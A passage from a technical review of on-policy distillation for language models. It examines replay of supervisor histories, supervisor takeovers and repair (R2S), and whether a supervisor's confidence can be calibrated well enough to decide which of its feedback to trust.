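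The derivation also has a gap. The exact weights redistribute training among different histories at the same turn, without changing each turn's share. A weight that depends only on the turn t can only move training between turns, and ReOPD uses it to move training from late turns to early ones. The bound doesn't justify this, since the ideal objective counts all turns equally, so the case for the schedule is empirical.

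### What replay gained

On mathematics problems with a Python tool, replay did better than ordinary on-policy distillation in all four pairings Liao and colleagues tried. The figures are averages over six benchmarks. The supervisor's lead is its score minus the student's score before distillation.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor's lead | Ordinary distillation | ReOPD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
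| Qwen3-8B, 4B student | 4.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4B student | 10.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8B student | 15.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4B student | 17.7 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 1.4 |

According to the theory, replay should help most when the gap between the models is wide, because a weak student drifts further from what its supervisor would do. Replay helped most in the pairing where the supervisor's lead in accuracy was smallest, and least in the two where it was widest, although Liao and colleagues say that their results confirm the theory. The theory defines the gap by the divergence between the two models' probabilities, and the pairings could rank differently on that measure. But these four results give developers no basis for using benchmark scores to decide when to replay.

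On question answering with a search tool, the two methods tied, averaging 40.5 and 40.6 with one supervisor and 39.0 and 39.1 with another. Liao and colleagues interpret this as a case where the supervisor stays reliable on the student's histories, but they inferred that reliability from the tie. Their interpretation is plausible because each episode allowed at most four searches, which left the student little room to drift. The tie is still a good result for the method that needs no tools during training.

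One experiment varied only which model generated the saved histories, keeping the same supervisor (Qwen3-8B) and 4-billion-parameter student. The student did best with the supervisor's own histories and worse with those from larger or stronger models. If mistakes in the histories were the only problem, histories from a stronger model should have helped, because they contain fewer mistakes.

This is better evidence for an effect of familiarity than the mathematics results, and it strengthens the case that foreign text can do harm without containing errors. Liao and colleagues overstate it by calling it a direct test of the supervisor's reliability, since they measured how good the student became, not how good the scores were. A stronger model's histories may also be further from anything the student would reach, in which case the first term of the bound would explain the result just as well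 as the second. A smaller comparison fits either explanation. Histories from the whole course of the supervisor's reinforcement learning, including its weaker early versions, worked as well as histories from the finished supervisor (53.7 against 53.4).

### A harder test on long tasks

*Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ReOPD on much longer tasks. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real software bugs, and episodes averaged about 85 turns. The 9-billion-parameter student solved 53.2% of the tasks before training, and the 27-billion-parameter supervisor solved 67.2%.

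Ordinary distillation on the student's own histories raised its score to 56.3%, or to 57.7% when the supervisor scored only one random turn per episode. Replaying the supervisor's histories with equal weight on every turn gave 53.7%, and ReOPD's decay gave 53.9% with the best κ that Hou and colleagues found (0.9). So replay lost most of the gain from ordinary distillation, and the decay recovered almost none of it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the student started at 42.5% and reached 47.2% with ordinary distillation, 47.1% with the one-turn version, 45.9% with plain replay and 45.5% with ReOPD.

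The comparison between one random turn and plain replay is fairly well controlled, because both update on a single turn that the current student has just written. They differ mainly in who produced the preceding history, and scores were 4.0 points higher with the student's own histories. Liao and colleagues list long tasks among the conditions that should favour the supervisor's histories. But here the student evidently lost more from irrelevant histories than it gained from any improvement in the feedback.

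Two further results from Hou and colleagues suggest why. When the student played the opening turns of a tenth of the saved histories and the supervisor finished them, the score rose from 53.7% to 55.1%. And when a model looked back over each finished episode and selected the turns that later events had shown to matter, the score reached 57.3%, while a random selection of the same size stayed at 53.7%. In a long debugging session the decisive diagnosis or correction can come at any point. Even with κ at 0.9, only about 1.5% of the training falls after turn 40. (Their complete method, which also filters by the supervisor's confidence, reached 59.5%.)

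They also found a direct sign of unfamiliarity in the supervisor, which was less sure of the next token just after taking over from the student. The probability it gave its most likely token averaged 2.1 percentage points lower over the first three turns than over later ones. This drop is small and soon fades, and lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

### Letting the supervisor take over

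*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* raises a more basic objection. If the supervisor could not handle student histories, it should fail when it acts from them. The researchers tested this in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The supervisor was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was Qwen3.5-4B.

The untrained student first played the training tasks. In each episode, the researchers found the turn where its written reasoning diverged most from the supervisor's probabilities, and they kept the states with the largest divergences across all episodes. The main analysis uses the states from turn five onwards, between 682 and 814 per environment. The supervisor took over from each state eight times and played to the end. It finished the task more often than the student had from the same states, with rates of 44.2% against 39.9%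 on ALFWorld, 10.2% against 6.1% on WebShop, and 27.5% against 18.6% on ScienceWorld.

The supervisor's ordinary token scores still fail to penalize the student's delays, which the paper attributes to scoring each token without seeing how the episode ends. The paper calls this difference between what a supervisor can do and what a student learns from its scores the "rollout–scorer gap". If this explanation is right, keeping to familiar states would not fix the problem.

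When the supervisor plays whole episodes, it scores 63.1% on ALFWorld and 33.5% on WebShop, which is 19 and 23 points better than when it takes over. These gaps are weaker evidence than they first look because the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The takeovers used training tasks and more random sampling, started with several turns already used (WebShop allows only 15), and came from states chosen for strong disagreement, which may mostly occur in hard tasks. Most of these differences should affect the student too, so its own results can serve as a rough control.

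| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, whole episodes | 63.1 | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Student, whole episodes | 43.4 | 33.7 | 28.0 |
| Supervisor's lead | 19.7 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| Supervisor, from the chosen states | 44.2 | 10.2 | 27.5 |
| Student, from the chosen states | 39.9 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| Supervisor's lead | 4.3 | 4.1 | 8.9 |

On WebShop the student's success fell even further than the supervisor's, so the supervisor's large drop there probably reflects the choice of states. On ScienceWorld the supervisor's lead grew, so there is no sign that it was especially harmed there either. On ALFWorld, however, the student did almost as well from the chosen states as over whole episodes, while the supervisor lost most of its lead. Continuing from another agent's history seems to have hurt the supervisor there, though the paper's average success rates don't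 show it.

The paper also reports that takeovers "rescued" 45.2% of the states from which the student went on to lose on ALFWorld, 14.4% on WebShop and 51.7% on ScienceWorld. A state counts as rescued if at least one of the eight takeovers succeeds, but the student had only one try. A supervisor with a 7% chance of succeeding from each lost state would rescue about 45% of them in eight independent attempts. The supervisor's average success rate could be higher, since takeovers may succeed often from some states and never from others. But a student given eight new attempts would also rescue some states. On WebShop, all eight takeovers failed from 86% of the lost states, which hardly supports the paper's claim that the student has not drifted beyond what the supervisor can handle.

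Results from the other pairings support the objection more. Across all the selected states, including early turns, takeovers did better than the student in eleven of twelve combinations of models and environment. With a 2-billion-parameter student, the 9-billion-parameter supervisor finished 31.2% of its ScienceWorld takeovers, close to its 32.0% over whole episodes, although the student managed only 1.2%. The much weaker student had apparently done little to reduce the supervisor's chance of success.

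In one case the student's history even helped the supervisor. A 30-billion-parameter supervisor completed only 2.9% of WebShop episodes alone, mostly because it kept answering without calling the action tool. When it took over from the two students it taught, it completed 14.0% and 31.7%. Presumably their histories contained proper calls that it could copy.

### Are the scores really worse than the actions?

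The evidence about the scores comes from measuring how they change when the supervisor's prompt includes one of its own successful takeovers. On ALFWorld, including the takeover lowered the probability the supervisor gave to hedging words such as "maybe" by 8.2% and to searching words such as "look" by 6.2%, compared with 3.5% for the rest of the student's reasoning. The pattern was similar on WebShop and stronger on ScienceWorld.

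These are relative changes, so a word with a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.46. They are less specific to delay than the paper's account suggests. Words of commitment, such as "take" and "put", fell by 6.1% on ALFWorld, about as much as the searching words. The probabilities of the student's tool calls barely changed. The researchers think this is because the reasoning before a call has already settled the action, which is reasonable. Still, part of the drop in word probabilities may come from the prompt, which presents the takeover as an expert's successful walkthrough and could make any other way of writing less likely.

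A second difficulty is that the supervisor often runs out of turns too. On held-out tasks from familiar task types, it did so in 39.8% of ALFWorld episodes, 56.7% of WebShop episodes and 35.7% of ScienceWorld episodes, compared with 34.3%, 55.9% and 31.9% for the student trained on its ordinary scores. The student has learned to behave much like its supervisor, so much of the problem lies in the supervisor's typical behaviour, and only the rest can come from a gap between acting and scoring.

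### Repairing the supervisor

The paper's remedy, Rollout-to-Scorer Distillation (R2S), changes the supervisor before it teaches the student. The supervisor takes over eight times from each of up to 2,400 states. A check then picks out the takeovers that seem to have finished the task, and R2S keeps the shortest. With this takeover in its prompt, the supervisor scores the rest of the student's original episode. A copy of the supervisor learns to give the same scores without the takeover. This copy then supervises ordinary on-policy distillation, so the student never sees a takeover.

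The researchers compared R2S with three other methods for training agents, two of which keep the student closer to the supervisor by shortening its early episodes or giving some of its turns to the supervisor. R2S scored highest in all twelve combinations of supervisor, student and environment. It beat the best of the other three methods by an average of 12.8 points, with an average margin of 17.0 points for the 9-billion-parameter supervisor and 8.5 for the 30-billion-parameter one. Most combinations had only one training run, but gains of this size are unlikely to be noise. The comparison did not include ReOPD.

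R2S can check takeovers by their agreement with each other or by a language model's judgment, so it doesn't officially need the task's reward. On ALFWorld, though, an episode ends early only if it succeeds, so a vote among takeovers that ended early is in effect a vote among successes. Agreement is more informative on WebShop, where an agent can finish by buying the wrong item. With the 4-billion-parameter student, the WebShop result was 63.1% with a vote, 55.9% with a language model's judgment, 65.0% with the true reward, and 34.6% with no repair.

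R2S clearly works, but it also improves the supervisor by selecting the supervisor's shortest successful attempts and training it on what they reveal. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 81.9% on ALFWorld, 55.9% on WebShop and 47.8% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.1%, 33.5% and 32.0% for the original supervisor. If R2S only brought the scores up to the level of the supervisor's actions, the student should have ended up near the original supervisor's success rate.

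In an ablation (a test that removes part of a method), the researchers fine-tuned the supervisor to imitate the selected takeovers directly, without asking it to rescore any student text. The resulting student averaged 54.8% over the three environments, compared with 45.0% with the original supervisor and 61.9% with full R2S. Imitating good takeovers thus accounts for a little over half of the gain. The remaining seven points are the paper's best evidence that scores informed by the outcome teach something that better behaviour alone does not.

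The researchers also used Qwen3.5-4B as its own supervisor, so the student's histories could hardly be unfamiliar to it. Ordinary distillation changed its WebShop and ScienceWorld scores by less than half a point, so familiar states evidently do not guarantee useful feedback. The small change is expected, because two identical models assign identical probabilities and the signal starts at zero. After R2S, the same model's scores rose from 43.4% to 72.7% on ALFWorld, from 33.7% to 58.1% on WebShop and from 28.0% to 42.4% on ScienceWorld.

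### When the supervisor's advice suits only the supervisor

A supervisor can give advice that it could follow successfully but the student could not. *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a 32-billion-parameter supervisor and a 1.7-billion-parameter student on WebShop and ScienceWorld. From the same state, one branch took the student's action and the other took the supervisor's. The student then continued alone in both.

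Among the fifth of decisions where the two models' probabilities differed most, the supervisor's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases on average and success into failure in 10.8%. Harm was more common on WebShop, and rescue was more common on ScienceWorld. In another comparison, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also let the supervisor continue after its own action. In 20.6% of these decisions, the supervisor often finished the task from there, while the student rarely did.

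A successful takeover shows that a state is recoverable for a model that keeps making the supervisor's choices. It doesn't show that the student could recover, because the student gets advice about one turn and then has to make the later choices itself. Replay has the same limitation because it never runs the student's single turn, so the consequences of that turn stay unknown.

### Which explanation fits where

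Unfamiliarity and bad scoring probably matter to different degrees in different kinds of task. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* found that supervisors in mathematics often fail outright when they continue from a wrong prefix. Replay brought modest gains there. In agent tasks, the supervisor gets more feedback from the environment. If the student has searched the wrong cupboard, the supervisor can see that it is empty and go to another one, but it gets no such feedback about a lost minus sign. This would explain why takeovers work better in some agent tasks than continuations do in mathematics, although no study has compared the two directly.

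The rival methods in the R2S experiments offer some support for a milder version of Liao and colleagues' theory. With the 9-billion-parameter supervisor, the two methods that keep the student closer to the supervisor improved the 2-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld from 58.0% to 62.7% and 63.6%, but made the 4-billion-parameter student worse, from 65.8% to 59.6% and 61.6%. The results on ScienceWorld split the same way. This fits the idea that a weak student benefits from protection that a stronger one doesn't need, but the pattern did not hold consistently with the 30-billion-parameter supervisor.

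A developer can tell which problem is more serious by running takeovers. If the supervisor fails from the student's states but succeeds from its own, replay or earlier intervention may help, as long as the student still gets enough practice on its own histories. If takeovers succeed but the trained student keeps running out of turns, more familiar histories are unlikely to fix the scores, and repairing the supervisor is more likely to help. A developer can also combine the two remedies, since a repaired supervisor could score replayed turns.

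## What calibration would make confidence a reason for trust?

Takeovers and repeated continuations take a lot of compute, and a developer has to check how they end. Getting the supervisor's confidence takes almost no extra work, because the pass that scores the student's tokens already yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If low confidence reliably marked bad feedback, the developer could drop that feedback and keep the rest. Whether this works depends on what the confidence score measures and on the states where the developer tested it.

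### Ways to measure confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for several quantities that a supervisor can supply at a state s.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Top-token probability | The largest $\pi_T(v \mid s)$ over all tokens v |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid s)\log \pi_T(v \mid s)$, which is 0 when one token has all the probability |
| Answer likelihood | The product of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, or their geometric mean |
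| Agreement | The share of several sampled answers that match the most common one |
| Stated confidence | The number the supervisor writes when a prompt asks how sure it is |

Top-token probability and entropy concern only the next token, which can be uncertain for harmless reasons. Suppose the supervisor is starting line two of the solution to 3(x − 4) = x + 6 and gives a probability of 0.25 each to "Expand", "Distribute", "First" and "We". The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, though all four openings lead to x = 9. In line four, after the lost sign, the supervisor gives 0.97 to "−3", which is wrong. If the other 0.03 goes to a single token, the entropy is only 0.13. A developer who accepted feedback only at low entropy would therefore accept the feedback favoring "−3" and reject the feedback on line two.

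High entropy is also common in the supervisor's own text. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that 18.5% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's own solutions to competition problems had an entropy of at least 1.0. Citing earlier work, they regard such tokens as decision points where several paths are often valid.

Answer likelihood covers the whole answer but depends heavily on length. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a likelihood of about 0.00004. The geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length and stays at 0.99, but a single bad step barely changes it. If one of those tokens wrongly omits a minus sign and has probability 0.02, the mean falls only to 0.986.

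Agreement between solutions is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it concerns final answers. However, the supervisor must generate several solutions to measure it, and solutions that continue from the same prefix can share the same mistake. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, late continuations often repeated the student's wrong answer, so a vote among them could easily have selected that answer.

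### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. The probability on the left is over a particular distribution of cases. A claim that a supervisor is calibrated therefore says nothing definite until someone names the distribution of states.

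Calibration also depends on what counts as "right". If 97% of derivations that reach 2x = −6 go on to x = −3, the supervisor's 0.97 for "−3" is calibrated as a prediction of text, but it is badly wrong as the probability that the problem's answer is −3. For a partial solution, the probability that matters is usually the one that continuation accuracy estimates, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) calls the prefix success probability. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chance of success also depends on which model continues. A score could therefore be calibrated for the supervisor's continuations but far too high for the student's.

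The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a supervisor has confidence 0.9 at 60 states and gets 45 of them right, and has confidence 0.6 at another 40 and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the higher bin and zero in the lower one, so the ECE is 60/100 × 0.15 = 0.09.

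A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help anyone decide which feedback to keep. For example, a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 at every state has an ECE of zero, but its score is the same for reliable and unreliable feedback. AUROC measures how well a score separates the two, as the chance that a random reliable case gets a higher score than a random unreliable one. The constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, though, since halving every confidence value would make a well-calibrated score miscalibrated without changing its AUROC.

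Ranking is enough for choosing the best of several partial solutions, as Park and colleagues note, but deciding whether to accept a single piece of feedback requires either a calibrated confidence score or a cut-off fitted on relevant states.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) give an example of this difference in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics, rewarding each answer with a judge's probability that it was correct. The judge is their own company's product. On problems that the student mostly failed before training, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Training on these problems still raised the student's score on MATH500 by 1.9 points. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so an overestimate shared by all the answers cancels out. It would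 not cancel out under a rule that accepts every answer above a fixed probability.

### How the mix of states changes reliability

A supervisor's calibration can become much worse when the states it judges change, even if the supervisor doesn't. For example, when a hypothetical supervisor's confidence is 0.9, its feedback might be right 92% of the time on familiar states but only 52% of the time on states that follow a student error.

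| Share of familiar states | Share after student errors | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.95(0.92) + 0.05(0.52) = 0.90 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80(0.92) + 0.20(0.52) = 0.84 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50(0.92) + 0.50(0.52) = 0.72 |

A developer who tests the supervisor on the mix in the top row will find perfect calibration at this level of confidence. If the developer then uses the supervisor on a weak student whose states look like the bottom row, more than a quarter of the confident feedback will be wrong. Accuracy falls by 0.40 times the increase in the share of states after errors. Here that share rises by 0.45, so accuracy falls by 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18.

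The supervisor's ECE in the top row is zero only because its errors cancel in the average. It is slightly underconfident on the many familiar states and badly overconfident on the few others. An ECE of zero over a mixture of states therefore doesn't show that the supervisor is calibrated on any part of it.

The shares in the table refer to states where confidence is 0.9, not to all the student's states. Suppose half of all states follow an error, but the supervisor's confidence reaches 0.9 at only a fifth of those, compared with four fifths of the familiar ones. Then only 20% of the confident feedback comes after errors, and the accuracy of all the confident feedback is 0.84. So confident feedback loses less accuracy if the supervisor's confidence usually drops after a student error. The drop has to be large, though, and Hou and colleagues measured an average drop of 2.1 percentage points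 when a supervisor took over from a student.

### When to accept the feedback

How accurate feedback has to be depends on what it costs to be wrong. Suppose correct feedback improves the student by an amount G, wrong feedback harms it by L, and ignored feedback changes nothing. If the chance of being right is p, accepting the feedback is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

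If gain and loss are equal, feedback is worth accepting whenever it is right more than half the time. If an error does three times as much harm as a correct judgment does good (G = 1, L = 3), feedback must be right more than 75% of the time.

A developer who trusts the supervisor's reported confidence of 0.9 will accept all of this feedback. Its average value per state is 0.90 − 3(0.10) = 0.60 on the mix with 95% familiar states, but 0.72 − 3(0.28) = −0.12 on the even mix. Training on the even mix therefore does harm on average, even though the reported confidence is well above the threshold. The average value is zero when 42.5% of the confident feedback follows student errors.

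Recalibrating on the even mix would replace 0.9 with 0.72, and the developer would then reject all the feedback. That would avoid the harm but also lose the good feedback. Feedback on familiar states is worth 0.68 and feedback after errors −0.92, so accepting only the familiar half would be worth 0.34 per state over the whole mix. To get that benefit, the developer needs a signal that ranks familiar states above states reached after errors. Calibration alone can't supply one, and a supervisor's confidence may not either, since *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 on code.

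The rule's inputs are hard to estimate because gain and loss are changes in the student's later performance, and they probably vary from state to state. Feedback is also rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, since a supervisor can reward both sound algebra and a wrong final answer in the same solution. If the developer has another training signal worth V at the same state, the threshold rises to (L + V)/(G + L). With V = 0.2 in the example, it rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

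### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

Earlier research on image classifiers showed that calibration depends on the test data. Guo and colleagues compared an old-fashioned 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the modern network, though more accurate, was substantially overconfident. They found that temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, was a surprisingly effective remedy. They choose the constant using a validation set, which they assume has the same distribution as the test data.

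*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens without that assumption by distorting the images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, in 80 ways, such as adding blur. Temperature scaling lowered the median ECE over these versions from 0.127 to 0.049, but the ECE was still 0.18 or more on a quarter of them. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did better, with a median ECE of 0.037 and an ECE of at least 0.11 on the worst quarter.

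One of their experiments resembles the mixture example. They trained classifiers on the DNA of 10 classes of bacteria and then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Accuracy was about 80% on the familiar classes. On the mix, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with confidence of 0.9 or higher. This is a harsher test than a student's errors would be, because a classifier can't be right about a class it has no label for, while a supervisor can still give good feedback after an error.

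A network's confidence doesn't have to fall as inputs become less like its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a large class of classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function plus a constant. An input that moves away from the origin in almost any direction eventually stays in one region, where the gap between one class's score and the others grows without limit and that class's probability approaches 1. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature only delays this, and a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will not reject inputs that are far enough away.

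The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It applies even less to language models, which read tokens from a finite vocabulary, so evidence about them has to come from experiments.

### Recent results for language models

Park and colleagues examined process reward models, which score each step of a solution, much as a supervisor scores a student's work. Interpreted as probabilities of success, the scores tended to be too high. The overestimate was larger when a weaker model had to continue the solution and when the problems were harder than those the reward model was trained on. This pattern would do the most damage in distillation, where students are weak by design. Standard methods such as temperature scaling did not correct the overestimate.

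Difficulty alone can change a model's calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A model with this pattern could look well calibrated on a test set that balances easy and hard problems and still be overconfident on the problems that a weak student fails.

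Calibration adjustments that work on one set of tasks often work less well on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that, on shifted data, temperature scaling removed only part of a language model's overconfidence, and high-confidence answers were still right less often than their probabilities implied. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to report confidence both before and after they reason. This improved calibration on two question sets unlike the training data, but some miscalibration remained.

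*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that adjusting a model's confidence scores can make them less well calibrated on new data. The paper's method learns to predict how far a model's sampled answers agree. When the language of the problems changed, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that based its predictions on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did worse than the raw probabilities when it was applied to a different set of mathematics problems. The paper attributes this to the relationship between token probability and agreement, which differs from one dataset to another.

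A model's confidence in a text can also depend on whose turn the text appears in. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the identical answer came from a user. On-policy distillation normally places the student's text in the supervisor's turn, so it may raise the supervisor's confidence in the student's errors.

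Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the closest test of calibration during training. They fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models and kept them fixed while the student trained. The judge's ECE over the student's 25,600 answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for ordinary token probabilities from the same underlying model, calibrated the same way. So calibration on other models' work can carry over to a student as it changes. But this student changed only modestly, from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, and the judge was given complete answers rather than partial ones. The overestimate on hard problems, 0.28 against 0.17, also occurred with this fixed calibration.

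### Guarantees for a judge that may abstain

Some methods don't need calibrated confidence because they choose the confidence cut-off directly from labelled cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops one for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least the cut-off, λ, and otherwise abstains. The aim is for at least a fraction 1 − α of the verdicts it gives to agree with people's preferences.

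To choose λ, the method starts with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999, and counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with human labels in a calibration set. It then computes an upper confidence limit on the true rate of disagreement. The method lowers the cut-off in small steps until this limit exceeds α, then sets λ to the last cut-off that passed. With α = 0.10 and a permitted failure rate of δ = 0.10, five disagreements in 100 accepted cases give an upper limit of about 0.091, which passes. Six disagreements would fail because the limit would be above 0.10, even though the observed rate would be only 6%.

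This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, accepted verdicts meet the target. The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, even a badly calibrated one, though a poor measure makes the judge abstain more often.

Jung and colleagues' full system passes cases from cheaper judges to GPT-4 when the cheaper judges' confidence is too low. On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, it met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave verdicts on 55.7% of the cases. When they instead accepted every verdict for which GPT-4's unadjusted confidence was above 0.90, they met the target in only 42% of splits.

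They also compared measures of confidence, using GPT-4-turbo on questions to chat assistants:

| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

For the last measure, the judge repeats the same judgment, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averages the results. Confidence then falls when the simulated people disagree. This suits questions of preference, but it would help less when a student has dropped a minus sign if every repetition accepted the same wrong line.

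The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are drawn independently from the distribution the judge will work on. Training a student breaks this assumption because every update changes the student and the states it reaches. In the mixture example with α = 0.25, feedback at confidence 0.9 would easily pass calibration on a large set with 95% familiar states. On the even mix, that feedback would be only 0.72 accurate, below the guaranteed 0.75, and the procedure would not detect the failure.

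To test a shift, Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. Their method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, although at a target of 85%, the share of cases with a verdict fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is encouraging, but they divided the chatbots at random, so the test group was as likely to be easier to judge as harder, whereas a student's states change in a particular direction, partly because of the feedback itself.

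That direction isn't always bad, because a student that improves makes fewer errors. But the errors that remain may be the ones its supervisor misses. Suppose that 10 of every 100 steps contain an error, and the supervisor catches eight of them and never objects to a correct step. It then judges 98 of the 100 steps correctly. If training turns the eight caught errors into correct steps, the supervisor still judges 98 steps correctly, but the share of errors it catches falls from 80% to zero. Real training would be less tidy, but overall accuracy would not reveal this kind of change.

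### What a calibration set would have to contain

To make confidence a reason for trust, a developer would need labelled states from the student at its current stage of training. Each entry would record the problem, the student's prefix, the supervisor's confidence at that point and whether the supervisor was right. The prefix would have to appear exactly as it does in training, in the same turn and with the same instructions, because of the effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

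The calibration set would also need enough states from incorrect rollouts, especially states late in the rollout. The supervisor's accuracy declines as an incorrect rollout continues, so Wang and colleagues distil on the whole of a successful answer but only on the opening part of a failed one. Pooling all positions and outcomes would average over these differences in accuracy.

Deliberately sampling states that follow errors takes far fewer states than random sampling. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.72 from the required 0.75 takes about 900 independent states, if the difference is to be twice the standard error. Distinguishing 0.52 from 0.75 takes only about 20, but if 5% of states follow errors, a random sample would need about 400 states to include those 20. The states should come from different problems, since several cuts of one rollout can share a mistake and so aren't independent.

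To get labels, Park and colleagues have a model continue many times from each prefix and record the share of correct answers. They need a separate estimate for each prefix because they train a network to predict it. A developer who only wants the average accuracy at a given level of confidence gets a better estimate from one continuation from each of 900 states than from 16 from each of 56. In either case, to test whether the supervisor can recover, the supervisor itself has to write the continuations. Labels for its token scores are harder to get, because a supervisor that recovers well can still score tokens badly.

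Park and colleagues train their network to predict a low percentile of the success rate as well as the median. If the predicted 10th percentile is above the admission threshold, the true rate should be above it in about nine cases out of ten. This adds some caution about individual states, but the percentile is estimated from the calibration data and can be wrong when the states change.

How often to renew the set is an open question. One way to limit the work would be to track the share of wrong rollouts at every update, which only requires checking the student's answers, and to measure the supervisor's accuracy within each group less often. In the mixture example, this would detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.72, but not a supervisor that gradually gets worse on the errors that remain.

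Measuring the supervisor's calibration requires a verifier or some other source of correct answers. A developer who has one for every problem can already separate right from wrong rollouts and needs the supervisor's confidence less. Confidence would be most valuable on problems without a verifier, but there the developer has to rely on calibration measured on problems that have one. Those measurements apply only if a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on both kinds of problem.

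## What has been gained by weighting feedback by the supervisor's confidence?

Several methods from 2026 use the supervisor's confidence during distillation without first calibrating it. Most of them raise the student's average score by one to five points over a version that ignores confidence, so the signal has some use, but it is less clear that it identifies wrong feedback. Dropping the least confident feedback also shortens the text the student trains on and removes noise, and either change could help even if confidence were unrelated to correctness. A control that drops the same amount of feedback at random or by position can separate these explanations, but only some of the experiments include one.

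### Confidence falls as the student's text gets longer

The main argument for watching confidence comes from Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*. On AIME problems, they let a 32-billion-parameter supervisor take over after a 1.5-billion-parameter student had written prefixes of different lengths. As the student's prefix grew, the supervisor's continuation accuracy and top-token probability both fell. Its confidence stayed much higher on text it had written itself. They call the decline Supervision Fidelity Decay.

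Their fitted curve for the supervisor's accuracy falls from about 0.70 to 0.48 after 14,000 tokens of student text. After distillation, it falls from 0.70 to 0.31. They interpret the steeper fall as a vicious cycle, in which poor feedback on late text lets the student drift further. Another possible explanation is that distillation taught the student to finish easier problems sooner. The answers still running at 14,000 tokens would then come from harder problems, on which the supervisor would do worse anyway.

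Liu, Lou and colleagues also conclude that top-token probability is a good proxy for the quality of supervision, because it falls along with continuation accuracy. By that standard, the number of tokens written so far would also be a good proxy. Probability and accuracy both decline with length, so they would correlate even if probability couldn't distinguish good states from bad ones of the same length, which is what a developer needs it to do.

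They say an unsure supervisor does harm because it stops distinguishing between tokens. They are right that if it gave every token the same probability, the signal log π_T − log π_θ would depend only on the student. But such a signal weakens the student's existing habits, whereas they argue that it entrenches them. Suppose that after the lost sign the student gives 0.8 to carrying on with the algebra and 0.2 to "Wait", and the supervisor gives 0.5 to each. The signal is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for carrying on and log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92 for "Wait", so training moves the student towards an even split, which is an improvement here.

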